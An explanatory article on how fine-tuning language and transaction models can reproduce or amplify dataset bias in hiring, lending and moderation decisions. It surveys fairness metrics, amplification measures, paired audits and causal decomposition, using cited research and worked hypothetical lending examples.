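# How fine-tuning can amplify dataset bias and lead to discriminatory automated decisions

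## Fine-tuning, dataset bias and what counts as amplification

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model on a smaller dataset to make it perform a particular task or behave in a particular way. Employers, lenders and online platforms use it to turn general models into tools that score job applicants, predict loan defaults or flag posts for removal. A dataset is biased when its examples or labels put one group of people at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the task. A model fine-tuned on such a dataset may reproduce the disadvantage in its decisions. It may also increase the disadvantage, which researchers call bias amplification.

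The people at risk usually belong to a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. Researchers disagree about how often fine-tuning leaves these people worse off. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they measure "amplification" from different starting points.

### From pretrained model to decision

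A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, initially set at random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts that text well. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The pretrained model has learned patterns in its text, including which occupations tend to appear near which names and pronouns. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model is generally not yet suited to a practical task.

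The developer then fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and match human preferences, a stage called post-training. In one common method, the developer supplies example requests with good answers. In another, people compare the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. The judgments of those people shape the model before any employer or bank has received it.

An organisation that has a decision to make then fine-tunes the model again on its own records. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open-source model family, explains that each stage of training starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. The starting model is therefore the model just before the fine-tuning under discussion. It may be a pretrained model or may already have been fine-tuned several times, and a bias in it may come from any earlier stage of training.

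An organisation can fine-tune a model on its own records of user behaviour. In *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-source model with 1.7 billion weights on logs of whether members clicked on, applied for or dismissed job listings. They used that model and another that judges relevance to train a smaller one, which ranks the top 250 results of a search. The system affects which vacancies a job seeker sees first, though not whom an employer hires.

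Banks also fine-tune models pretrained on customer records rather than ordinary prose. At Revolut, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (*PRAGMA*, 2026) pretrained a model on 26 million customer records containing 24 billion events, such as card payments and taps in the app. They then fine-tuned it to predict whether a borrower would default within the first 12 months. On one measure of accuracy, it did 13% better than the same network trained for that task from scratch, which helps explain why a lender would want a pretrained model. Another bank, Nubank, already uses a model of transaction records for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers, according to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025).

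Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or only a few. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, which takes a great deal of memory. The cheaper way is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula

W′ = W + γBA

where W is one of the model's original grids of weights, B and A are two much thinner grids, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness (the "rank") of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only B and A.

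In experiments on small and medium-sized datasets, Thinking Machines found that LoRA, a type of adapter, performed as well as full fine-tuning, so it can presumably absorb a skew in such a dataset just as well. Most adapters use LoRA. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) collected 49,982 adapter configuration files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 48,007 of them specified LoRA. Adapters also make auditing easier because they leave the starting model unchanged, so anyone who has both the model and the adapter can run the same applications with the adapter and without it.

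The model usually outputs a score, which somebody has to turn into a decision by choosing a threshold ("shortlist everyone above 60") or by ranking the candidates and taking the top few. Suppose four applicants from one group score 72, 68, 61 and 55, and four from another score 70, 64, 58 and 52. A threshold of 57 admits three from each group. Raising it to 60 admits three from the first group and two from the second, with no change to the model.

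In practice, the choice of threshold can account for nearly all of a model's measured bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined an image-labelling model that earlier researchers had reported as amplifying gender bias. The model labelled people as men in 75.6% of cases, when the true share was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold so that the shares matched, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

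Ranking candidates creates additional problems. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, presented the same four candidates in all 24 possible orders and found that the order could change the outcome for identical qualifications. Fine-tuning may also help when a model gives separate ratings but not when it makes direct comparisons. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), it mostly reduced dialect bias in separate ratings. In direct comparisons, the gaps narrowed for some traits, such as determination, but widened for others, such as intelligence and laziness. A fairness test of the scores alone can therefore miss what happens to applicants when the model compares them.

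### How a fine-tuning dataset becomes skewed

The simplest defect in a dataset is a shortage of examples from one group. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) explains that standard training minimises the average error over the whole dataset, and a small group contributes little to that average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan records come from one minority. If the model is wrong about 20% of that minority and 2% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 2.9%, which looks excellent and puts little pressure on the model to improve during training.

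A dataset of past decisions can be biased even when it is large and accurately recorded. Suppose an employer's managers spent ten years passing over women who had taken career breaks. A model fine-tuned on their shortlists is trained to treat "not shortlisted" as the correct answer for these women, and the better it learns the task, the more consistently it rejects them. Training on outcomes instead of decisions only partly solves this. A bank can observe a default only where it made a loan, so its earlier refusals still determine whose repayments the model can learn from.

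Labels can also reflect the views of the annotators who assign them. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, cites work that found significant gender bias in how annotators had labelled facial expressions. Labelling a face "angry" or "happy" requires a judgement, even though the label reads like a plain description of the photograph. The same is true of labelling a post "toxic" or "offensive" in a content moderation dataset.

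All these defects can affect a protected group even when the dataset never mentions the group, because of proxies. A proxy is a feature, such as a name, postcode or dialect, that reveals group membership without stating it. Dehdashtian and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where postcodes carry information about race. Deleting the protected trait from the records, known as "fairness through unawareness", therefore often fails. Deletion is even harder in free text, because a résumé may indicate a person's sex or ethnicity through a first name, a school, a sports club and word choice, and removing one of these leaves the rest.

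### Two baselines for amplification

To say that a model has amplified a bias is to compare it with something. Two comparisons are common, and they answer different questions.

Amplification over the data means that the model's decisions differ more between groups than its training labels do. Wang and Russakovsky use the term this way, as do Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. Amplification over the starting model means that the fine-tuned model's decisions differ more between groups than the starting model's did. Taraghi and colleagues made this comparison between 235 fine-tuned variants and their four starting models. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) also uses the unmodified model as its reference.

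A model can do either without the other. The invented figures below show the gap between two groups' selection rates (the share of each group that receives the favourable decision).

| | Gap in the training labels | Gap in the starting model's decisions | Gap in the fine-tuned model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 10 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Lender B | 10 points | 2 points | 8 points |

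Lender A's model is more unequal than its training data (15 versus 10), but less unequal than it was before fine-tuning. Lender B's model is four times as unequal as it was before fine-tuning, but still less unequal than its training data. A researcher who compared each model only with its training data would therefore find amplification at Lender A but not Lender B, while one who compared it only with the model before fine-tuning would find the opposite, even though both had measured correctly.

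The choice also affects the remedy. Lender B started with a fairly unbiased model and made it more biased by fine-tuning it on its own records, so the records need attention. Lender A's starting model already had a large gap, which is a reason to look for a different model, although fine-tuning itself could also have produced the excess over the labels.

Sometimes one of the baselines is missing. Revolut's pretrained model made no predictions about default until fine-tuning added an output for them, so there were no earlier loan decisions to compare. With a commercial chat model, outsiders can often query the model but not see its training data. "The data" can also mean either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) measures amplification against the pretraining text, by comparing how often an occupation is associated with women in that text and in the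 model's output. That comparison does not show whether a model fine-tuned by a lender would be more skewed than the lender's own records.

### Reproducing a bias without amplifying it

Hall and colleagues warn that an amplification of zero means the predictions are as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased, while a negative value means the model has reduced the bias. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a perfectly accurate model always scores zero, because the measure treats the patterns in the data as the correct target. They therefore consider it less appropriate where the question is how to share out resources fairly, as it is with jobs and loans.

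St George's Hospital Medical School in London was an early case of a program reproducing discrimination in past human decisions. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to imitate them. It used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, but like a model fine-tuned on past decisions, it was designed to reproduce them. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from two proxies, surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

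The Commission for Racial Equality, the British regulator of the time, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. The medical editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) said that Franglen's rules had added no prejudice of their own and were "merely reflecting" what the selectors already did, but reproducing the selectors' bias did not excuse the school.

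The editorial's evidence for "merely reflecting" was a 90–95% correlation between the program's gradings and the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum reports the figure as the share of cases in which the two agreed. Even on that reading, they disagreed on 5–10% of the 2,000 applicants, or 100 to 200 people, which is more than the 60 thought to have suffered. If the disagreements fell mostly on women and on applicants with foreign names, the program could have amplified the panel's bias and still shown the same overall agreement. Checking for amplification therefore requires comparing the results for different groups.

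### Four views of what fine-tuning does

Many people are sure they know how fine-tuning affects bias, but *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) observes that some are sure a pretrained model's biases persist, while others are sure new data overwrites them. Research since then supports at least four positions. The first is that training exaggerates skew, so a model's decisions are more unequal than its labels. The second is that the pretrained model largely determines the bias, regardless of later data. The third is that data with no visible prejudice can create a bias that the starting model did not show. The fourth is that fine-tuning often does no harm to fairness, and improves it when the data is suitable.

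## How a change in bias is measured

The four views differ on whether fine-tuning makes decisions more unequal, so testing them requires measuring inequality before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed many measures, known as fairness metrics. These metrics can give conflicting results for the same model, so a study's conclusion may depend on which one it uses.

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 540 in group B. In the past, the lender's staff approved 60% of applicants from A and 48% from B. The lender fine-tunes a model on those past decisions. To measure how this changes the model's bias, it runs the same 2,000 applications through the model before and after fine-tuning.

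| | Approved in A | Of whom would repay | Approved in B | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 600 | 540 | 540 | 486 |
| Fine-tuned model | 620 | 558 | 420 | 378 |

After fine-tuning, group A has 20 more approvals and group B has 120 fewer.

### Metrics that compare decisions

The simplest metric divides one group's selection rate by the other's:

selection-rate ratio = P(approved | B) / P(approved | A)

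Here P(approved | B) is the share of group B that the model approves. US employment regulators apply a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to this ratio. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010, 2024). The rule concerns hiring rather than lending, and the National Law Review reported that one of the agencies was preparing in 2026 to rescind its guidelines on the subject, but the ratio is still an easy first check. It is exactly 0.80 for the lender's past decisions, 0.90 for the starting model and 0.68 for the fine-tuned model.

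The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which is above four-fifths. But the lender refuses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the second group's refusal rate is five times as high.

Demographic parity requires the selection rates to be equal:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

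Auditors usually report the difference between the two groups' approval rates in percentage points. For the lender, it grows from 6 points to 20. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by approving reliable borrowers in A and unreliable ones in B, as long as the approval rates matched. This might happen if the lender had little training data on B. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups repay at different rates. A perfect model for this lender would approve 600 people in A and 540 in B, the same 6-point gap as the starting model. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity better suited to employment and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required.

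Hardt and colleagues propose comparing only the people who merit the favourable decision. They call this equal opportunity:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

Equalized odds is a stricter condition from the same paper. It also requires equal approval rates among the people who would default:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

A perfect model satisfies both conditions, because it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default.

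Predictive parity reverses the order of the question. It starts with the people the model approved and asks how many of them repay:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

| | Starting model, A and B | Fine-tuned model, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% and 54% | 62% and 42% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 90% and 90% | 93% and 70% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 15% and 11.7% | 15.5% and 9.1% |
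| Would repay, among those approved | 90% and 90% | 90% and 90% |

Fine-tuning raises the equal-opportunity gap from 0 to 23 points, while predictive parity holds exactly both before and after. Predictive parity compares repayment rates only among approved borrowers, so it leaves out everyone the model refuses. The starting model refuses 54 people in group B who would have repaid, and the fine-tuned model refuses 162. The fine-tuned model approves far fewer people in group B, but those it approves are as likely to repay as before.

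Predictive parity is the easiest of these conditions for a lender to check, because it requires repayment records only for loans the lender made. A lender that looked only at those records would see a 10% default rate in both groups, before and after fine-tuning, and might conclude that nothing had changed. To estimate equal opportunity, it would also need evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could, for example, approve a small random sample of them or find out how they repaid loans from other lenders.

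Employers have a similar problem, because their only record of merit may be their managers' past opinions. If a model rejects every woman whom biased managers would have rejected, it makes no errors when measured against those opinions, and its equal-opportunity gap could be zero.

### Why a model cannot satisfy every metric

The starting model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, but fails equalized odds by 3.3 points. No adjustment could have met all three conditions without changing how accurate the model is. Chouldechova proved this with an equation that links the error rates of any yes-or-no prediction:

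FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the lending example, p is the share of a group that would repay, or the base rate. PPV is the share of approved applicants who would repay. FNR is the share of good borrowers whom the model refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves. Under the starting model, the equation gives an FPR of 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group A and 1.174 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.117 for group B. PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but p differs, so FPR has to differ too.

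Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that its score satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

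*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that about 80% of the people with a score of 80% repay in each group, and likewise for other scores. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who default also have the same average score in each group. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A system that comes close to meeting all three must also come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates.

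The results apply to human judgement as much as to models. They do not identify the correct metric, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. The choice depends on which mistake causes harm. If the concern is that creditworthy people cannot borrow, equal opportunity measures this directly. In content moderation, the harmful mistake is often removing a post that broke no rule, so the share of each group's acceptable posts that a model removes is more relevant.

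The impossibility results do not excuse the equal-opportunity gap in this lender's fine-tuned model. The starting model assessed the same applicants, with the same base rates, and achieved the same 90% repayment rate without such a gap. The difference in base rates explains 3.3 points of imbalance among defaulters, but not why the fine-tuned model refuses 30% of good borrowers in group B and 7% in group A.

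### Measuring amplification over the data

Each metric so far describes one set of decisions. An auditor can measure amplification over the starting model by calculating any of these metrics before and after fine-tuning. To measure amplification over the data, the auditor needs to compare the fine-tuned model's decisions with the training labels.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a widely used measure for image-labelling models, which they found amplified gender bias. They begin with a bias score, the share of an outcome that belongs to one group:

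b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times outcome o occurs with group g, and the sum runs over all groups. In the lender's past decisions, group A received 600 of 1,080 approvals, a score of 0.556. The fine-tuned model gives group A 620 of 1,040 approvals, a score of 0.596, so the bias has grown by 0.04. When there are many outcomes, Zhao and colleagues average the growth over them, counting only the pairs of outcome and group in which the group has more than an equal share of the outcome in the training labels (more than half, if there are two groups).

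Wang and Russakovsky identified three flaws in this measure, one of which arises when the groups differ in size. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 90 applicants from a large group and 20 of 30 from a small one. The large group has 60% of the approvals, so the measure treats it as the favoured group, although its members are half as likely to be approved. A model that rejected everyone in the large group and approved everyone in the small one would make the disparity as wide as possible, but its amplification score would be −0.6, which would count as a large reduction in bias.

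The measure is also flawed because it tracks only the favoured group's share of approvals. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, with 40 approvals in one and 10 in the other. If a model rejects everyone in the disfavoured group, amplification is 0.2. If it instead approves everyone in the favoured group, amplification is only 0.033. The gap in approval rates widens by 20 percentage points in both cases.

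The remaining flaw is that when a model predicts both the group and the outcome, the measure does not show which prediction raised the bias. In one set of photographs, men appeared in 70% of the images with keyboards according to the labels, but in 83% according to the model. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model too often labelled people near keyboards as men. It reported too few keyboards in pictures of men, so correcting the keyboard detector would have been the wrong remedy for the increase.

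Their replacement, BiasAmp, compares rates within each group. For the effect of group membership on decisions, the formula is

BiasAmp = [1 / (G × T)] × Σ [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

where G is the number of groups, T is the number of outcomes, and the sum runs over every pairing of the two. Δ is the model's rate for that group minus the rate in the labels. The switch y is 1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often in the labels than chance would produce, and 0 otherwise. It makes a change count as positive whenever it pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned.

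For the lender, T is 1 because approval is the only outcome to track. Group A's approval rate rises from 60% in the labels to 62%, so Δ is 0.02, and it keeps its sign because A was already favoured. Group B's rate falls from 48% to 42%, so Δ is −0.06. The sign flips because B was already disfavoured, giving 0.06. The average is 0.04. The same calculation gives −0.03 for the starting model, which was less unequal than the past decisions.

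With two groups and one yes-or-no decision, BiasAmp is half the change in the approval gap if the labels favour one group. Even a score as low as 0.04 means that the gap widened by 8 percentage points, for example from 12 in the labels to 20 in the model's decisions.

When Wang and Russakovsky applied BiasAmp to COMPAS, the result was close to zero at almost every threshold, although the error rates for black and white defendants differed widely. BiasAmp can also miss new bias when the labels are perfectly balanced. Suppose the lender had approved 50% of each group in the past and its fine-tuned model approved 60% of A and 40% of B. Neither group was favored in the past, so the formula has no existing bias to compare the changes against. A's 10-point rise and B's 10-point fall cancel out, and BiasAmp is zero despite the new 20-point gap.

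A later measure, directional predictability amplification (DPA), can detect this. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, train a small separate model to guess the labels from group membership alone, and another to guess the main model's decisions in the same way. If the guesses about the labels succeed at a rate Ψ_D and the guesses about the decisions at a rate Ψ_M, then

DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

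In the balanced case, an applicant's group predicts the past decisions with 50% accuracy and the model's decisions with 60% accuracy, so DPA is 0.09. To avoid mistaking ordinary errors for bias, Tokas and colleagues first flip labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model. They tested the measure on gender-balanced photographs, hiding more and more of each person so that the model had to infer gender from the surroundings. DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while BiasAmp stayed at zero.

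DPA has a drawback for decisions such as lending and hiring, because it treats data as unbiased only when every combination of group and outcome is equally common. Tokas and colleagues give the example of an employer that hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women. The hiring rates are equal, but DPA counts the data as biased, so they recommend BiasAmp for such cases. The problem also appears in the lending example, where the starting model halves the approval gap from 12 points to 6, yet its DPA is slightly positive. The model approves most people in both groups, so its decisions are a little easier to guess than the staff's. BiasAmp is therefore the better measure for most lenders and employers, but those with balanced past decisions should also check the selection rates.

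### Paired audits

A paired audit does not require training labels or repayment records. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, and compares the decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model then had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should go through to a telephone interview. The result is the callback gap, in percentage points:

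callback gap = [P(yes | White name) − P(yes | Black name)] × 100

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, evaluated 24,024 pairs of candidates. It accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by the total, gives a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points. The model gave both candidates the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs.

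McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the pairs with matching answers. If names made no difference, the other 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, with roughly 698 on each side. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic for GPT-3.5-turbo is about 186. If the names had no effect, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the names almost certainly affected the answers.

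The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement for four pairs, and a model may respond similarly to all four. They therefore repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time with a new random sample of advertisements, keeping each one's four pairs together. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. They also allowed for the number of models, because testing 14 unbiased models at the 5% level gives about an even chance of at least one false alarm. Under the stricter threshold of 0.36%, the racial gaps of two models were no longer significant.

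To audit fine-tuning, an organisation can submit the same pairs to the starting model and the fine-tuned model, then subtract the starting model's callback gap from the fine-tuned model's. It should test that difference directly. Suppose the starting model has a gap of 0.8 points and the fine-tuned model a gap of 1.0, each with a margin of error of 0.9. Only the fine-tuned model's gap is statistically significant, but the two gaps differ by just 0.2 points, which is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the gap.

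A more basic limitation is that paired audits detect only the effect of what the auditor changes. If the invented lender's model refuses group B applicants because of their postcodes, and the auditor changes only the name, both applications will have the same postcode and receive the same decision. The callback gap will be zero even though the selection rates differ by 20 points.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

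A gap in selection rates may come from real differences in qualifications, from proxies such as names and postcodes, or from both. Hardt and colleagues proved that no metric based only on groups, outcomes and predictions can always tell such cases apart, because different causes can produce identical figures. Telling them apart requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about which traits influence others.

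Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built one for résumé screening. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, using US surveys, census data and name records so that sex, race, age, education and experience would be related much as they are among real workers. Language models, and models that read résumés as images, scored each applicant from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then divided the effect of an applicant's sex or race on the score into parts:

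total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. The direct effect is the change in score when sex changes but qualifications and proxies keep the values they would have had if sex had not changed. To find the effect through qualifications, they let education and experience change as well, while holding the proxies fixed. The result can depend on whether the qualifications or the proxies change first, so they calculated it both ways and averaged the two.

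Separating the effects can reveal discrimination that is not visible in the total. Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. In 6 of them, the direct effect favoured one group and the indirect effects favoured the other, so the total was close to zero. An auditor who compared average scores would have missed both kinds of effect. In another 6, the disparity came only through qualifications, which an employer may be able to justify, and in a further 6 it came only through proxies. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 combinations. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

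Some of the "direct" discrimination may be proxy discrimination that the method's categories were too coarse to capture. Direct effects appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state the applicant's sex or race and had no photograph. The model must have inferred the trait from something else in the résumé, such as the name, and the method is supposed to count the influence of names as a proxy effect. But to make their estimates stable, Yu and colleagues merged categories in some variables that had many of them, which removed detail that the model could still use.

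Yu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing qualifications from proxies is also a moral and legal judgement. Treating years of experience as a qualification, for example, penalises people who took time off to raise children. The researchers have not yet tested their method on a model with a deliberately added bias, which would show whether it finds the right cause. For an organisation that fine-tunes a model, the method is most useful for finding where a change in bias comes from. If the effect through proxies grows after fine-tuning and the effect through qualifications does not, the model has probably learned to rely on the proxies in the new data.

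### Benchmarks and intrinsic scores

Many studies of fine-tuning measure bias with a standard set of questions instead of real or simulated decisions. One of the best known sets is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each question follows a short story about two people from different groups. In the ambiguous version, the story does not contain the answer. For example, the story might say that a young man and an old man both applied for a programming job, and the question might be which of them struggled with computers. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. A second version adds the missing fact to test whether the model uses it even when it contradicts a stereotype.

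For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions, correctly declines to choose in 800, and picks the stereotyped person in 140 of the other 200. The part in square brackets is 0.4, and the score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the model declines 950 times after fine-tuning and still picks the stereotyped person in 70% of the rest, the score falls to 0.02. The score falls only because the model declines more often. A model that ranks job applicants cannot decline, so the lower score might not mean less bias in hiring.

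Tests of intrinsic bias measure associations in a model apart from any task, so they are even further from a decision. The Word Embedding Association Test, for example, measures how closely a model associates words for women and men with words for family and careers. Wang and Russakovsky cite research showing that this test does not work on models such as BERT, which represent the same word differently in different sentences. In other tests, the model completes a sentence, and researchers have to decide what an unbiased completion would be. Wang and Russakovsky tested one model on pronouns and occupations and compared the same answers with several standards. Amplification was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the frequencies in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment statistics.

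Even a sound intrinsic score can be a poor guide to decisions. Fine-tuning can cause a model to reject applicants from certain postcodes without changing how strongly it associates "nurse" with "she". The intrinsic score would then stay the same while the lender's selection-rate ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.68. The score could also change without affecting lending decisions, since a stereotype about nurses may play no part in predicting who will repay a loan. An organisation therefore needs to measure its decisions directly to know whether they have become less fair.

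### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

Any of these metrics can change by chance, partly because the test includes a limited number of people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the fine-tuned model's 20-point approval gap is about 16 to 24 points. With 100 in each group, it would be about 6 to 34. Equal opportunity uses only the applicants who would repay, so it needs a larger test for the same precision.

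Training is also partly random. The training program usually shuffles the examples and may set any newly added weights at random, so fine-tuning twice on the same data produces two different models. Wang and Russakovsky found that such models tend to be about equally accurate but can differ considerably in fairness. Training rewards accuracy, and many different models can achieve it. In one experiment, they trained three types of image model five times each. The ranking by accuracy was consistent, but the confidence intervals for BiasAmp and for the gap in false-positive rates overlapped, so they could not say which type was fairer. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without a margin of error.

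The measured change in bias also depends on when training stops. Hall and colleagues, who averaged their results over 20 models, found that amplification can vary greatly during a single training run. Two teams using the same data and starting model could therefore reach different conclusions because one trained for longer.

Suppose the lender fine-tunes its model five times and finds approval gaps of 20, 14, 9, 17 and 11 points. The average is 14.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 20. All five gaps are above the starting model's 6 points, which is good evidence that fine-tuning on these records widens the gap. It is not clear that fine-tuning amplifies the 12-point gap in the training labels, because two of the five models have smaller gaps than that. A lender that trained only once might have confidently reported that the model amplified the gap in the labels, or that it didn't,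 depending on the run.

Repeated runs are necessary for judging a dataset or a training method, but applicants face only the one model the lender deploys. If that is the model with the 20-point gap, the average of 14.2 does not help them, so the lender also needs to test the model it deploys.

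## The view that training exaggerates the skew in its data

Some researchers hold that a model trained on skewed labels tends to make decisions that are more skewed than the labels. This can happen without anyone adding prejudice, because ordinary training rewards accuracy, and under some conditions the most accurate model is also a more unequal one. The case for this view rests partly on arithmetic and partly on experiments, most of them on image classifiers.

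### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose an employer's records contain 100 applications with identical values for every feature given to a model, and managers rejected 60 of them. A model trained on these records can correctly learn that such an application has a 60% chance of rejection. If the model always outputs the most likely label, it rejects all 100. If it instead chose labels at random using the learned probabilities, it would reject about 60, as the managers did.

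Suppose the managers rejected 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the applicants. A model that outputs the most likely label approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. Training for accuracy favours this outcome, because the most likely label matches the managers' decisions 60% of the time, while approving applicants at random at the managers' rate for each group matches them only 52% of the time. Ranking has the same effect. If the employer gives 100 places to the applicants with the highest scores, all 100 go to group A.

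*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a similar example with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training set has twice as many nurses as doctors and the pictures contain no other clue, the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse.

Real applications differ, and a model can decide many of them on the evidence. Suppose it can decide 80 of every 100 applications in each group this way, and approves the same share of them in both groups. The other 20 are toss-ups, of which the managers approved 60% in A and 40% in B. If the model approves every toss-up in A and none in B, the toss-ups add 20 points to the gap in its approval rates, compared with 4 points in the managers'. The amount of amplification therefore depends on how much uncertainty remains after the model has used everything in the application.

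Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out this dependence for normally distributed features. They measured how far a model over-predicts the more common outcome, rather than a gap between groups. If 75% of the labels are "approve" and the average approved and rejected applicants differ by only half a standard deviation, their formula implies that the best possible classifier approves about 99% of applicants. Any correction makes it less accurate, so they call this part of the bias unavoidable. The effect was similar but milder on real datasets. In a drug-use dataset whose features separated the outcomes poorly, the more common outcome made up 78% of the labels and about 90% of the predictions. In a breast cancer dataset whose features separated the outcomes well, the more common outcome was over-predicted by 2 percentage points.

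Moving the threshold can remove much of the effect when scores are well spread out, as Wang and Russakovsky found with their image-labelling model. It cannot help in the extreme case above, where everyone in a group has the same score. Drawing decisions at random would preserve the managers' proportions, but few employers would want to justify interviewing only one of two identical applicants. Operators can set a language model either to sample its answer from the probabilities it has computed or to always give the most likely answer. Many choose the most likely answer for yes-or-no decisions because it makes the results repeatable.

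### Early evidence from photographs

The best-known demonstration of amplification is from 2017, when Zhao and colleagues trained a model to label what was happening in a photograph and who was doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training images but only 16% in the model's predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%.

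The favoured gender's share grew by an average of 5 percentage points across the 212 activities, and by 7.2 points in activities where one gender already had more than 70% of the images. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The measure has the flaws that Wang and Russakovsky later identified, so the figures are better evidence that amplification happens than of its size.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining the model by adjusting its outputs so that the share of men and women in each activity stayed close to the share in the training set. This cut average amplification by about 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy, and raised the share of men among the predicted cooks to 20%. The result fits the likeliest-answer explanation, because so much of the skew could be removed at the output stage. But the adjustment aims only to return bias to its level in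 the training labels, which may already be unlawful for a lender.
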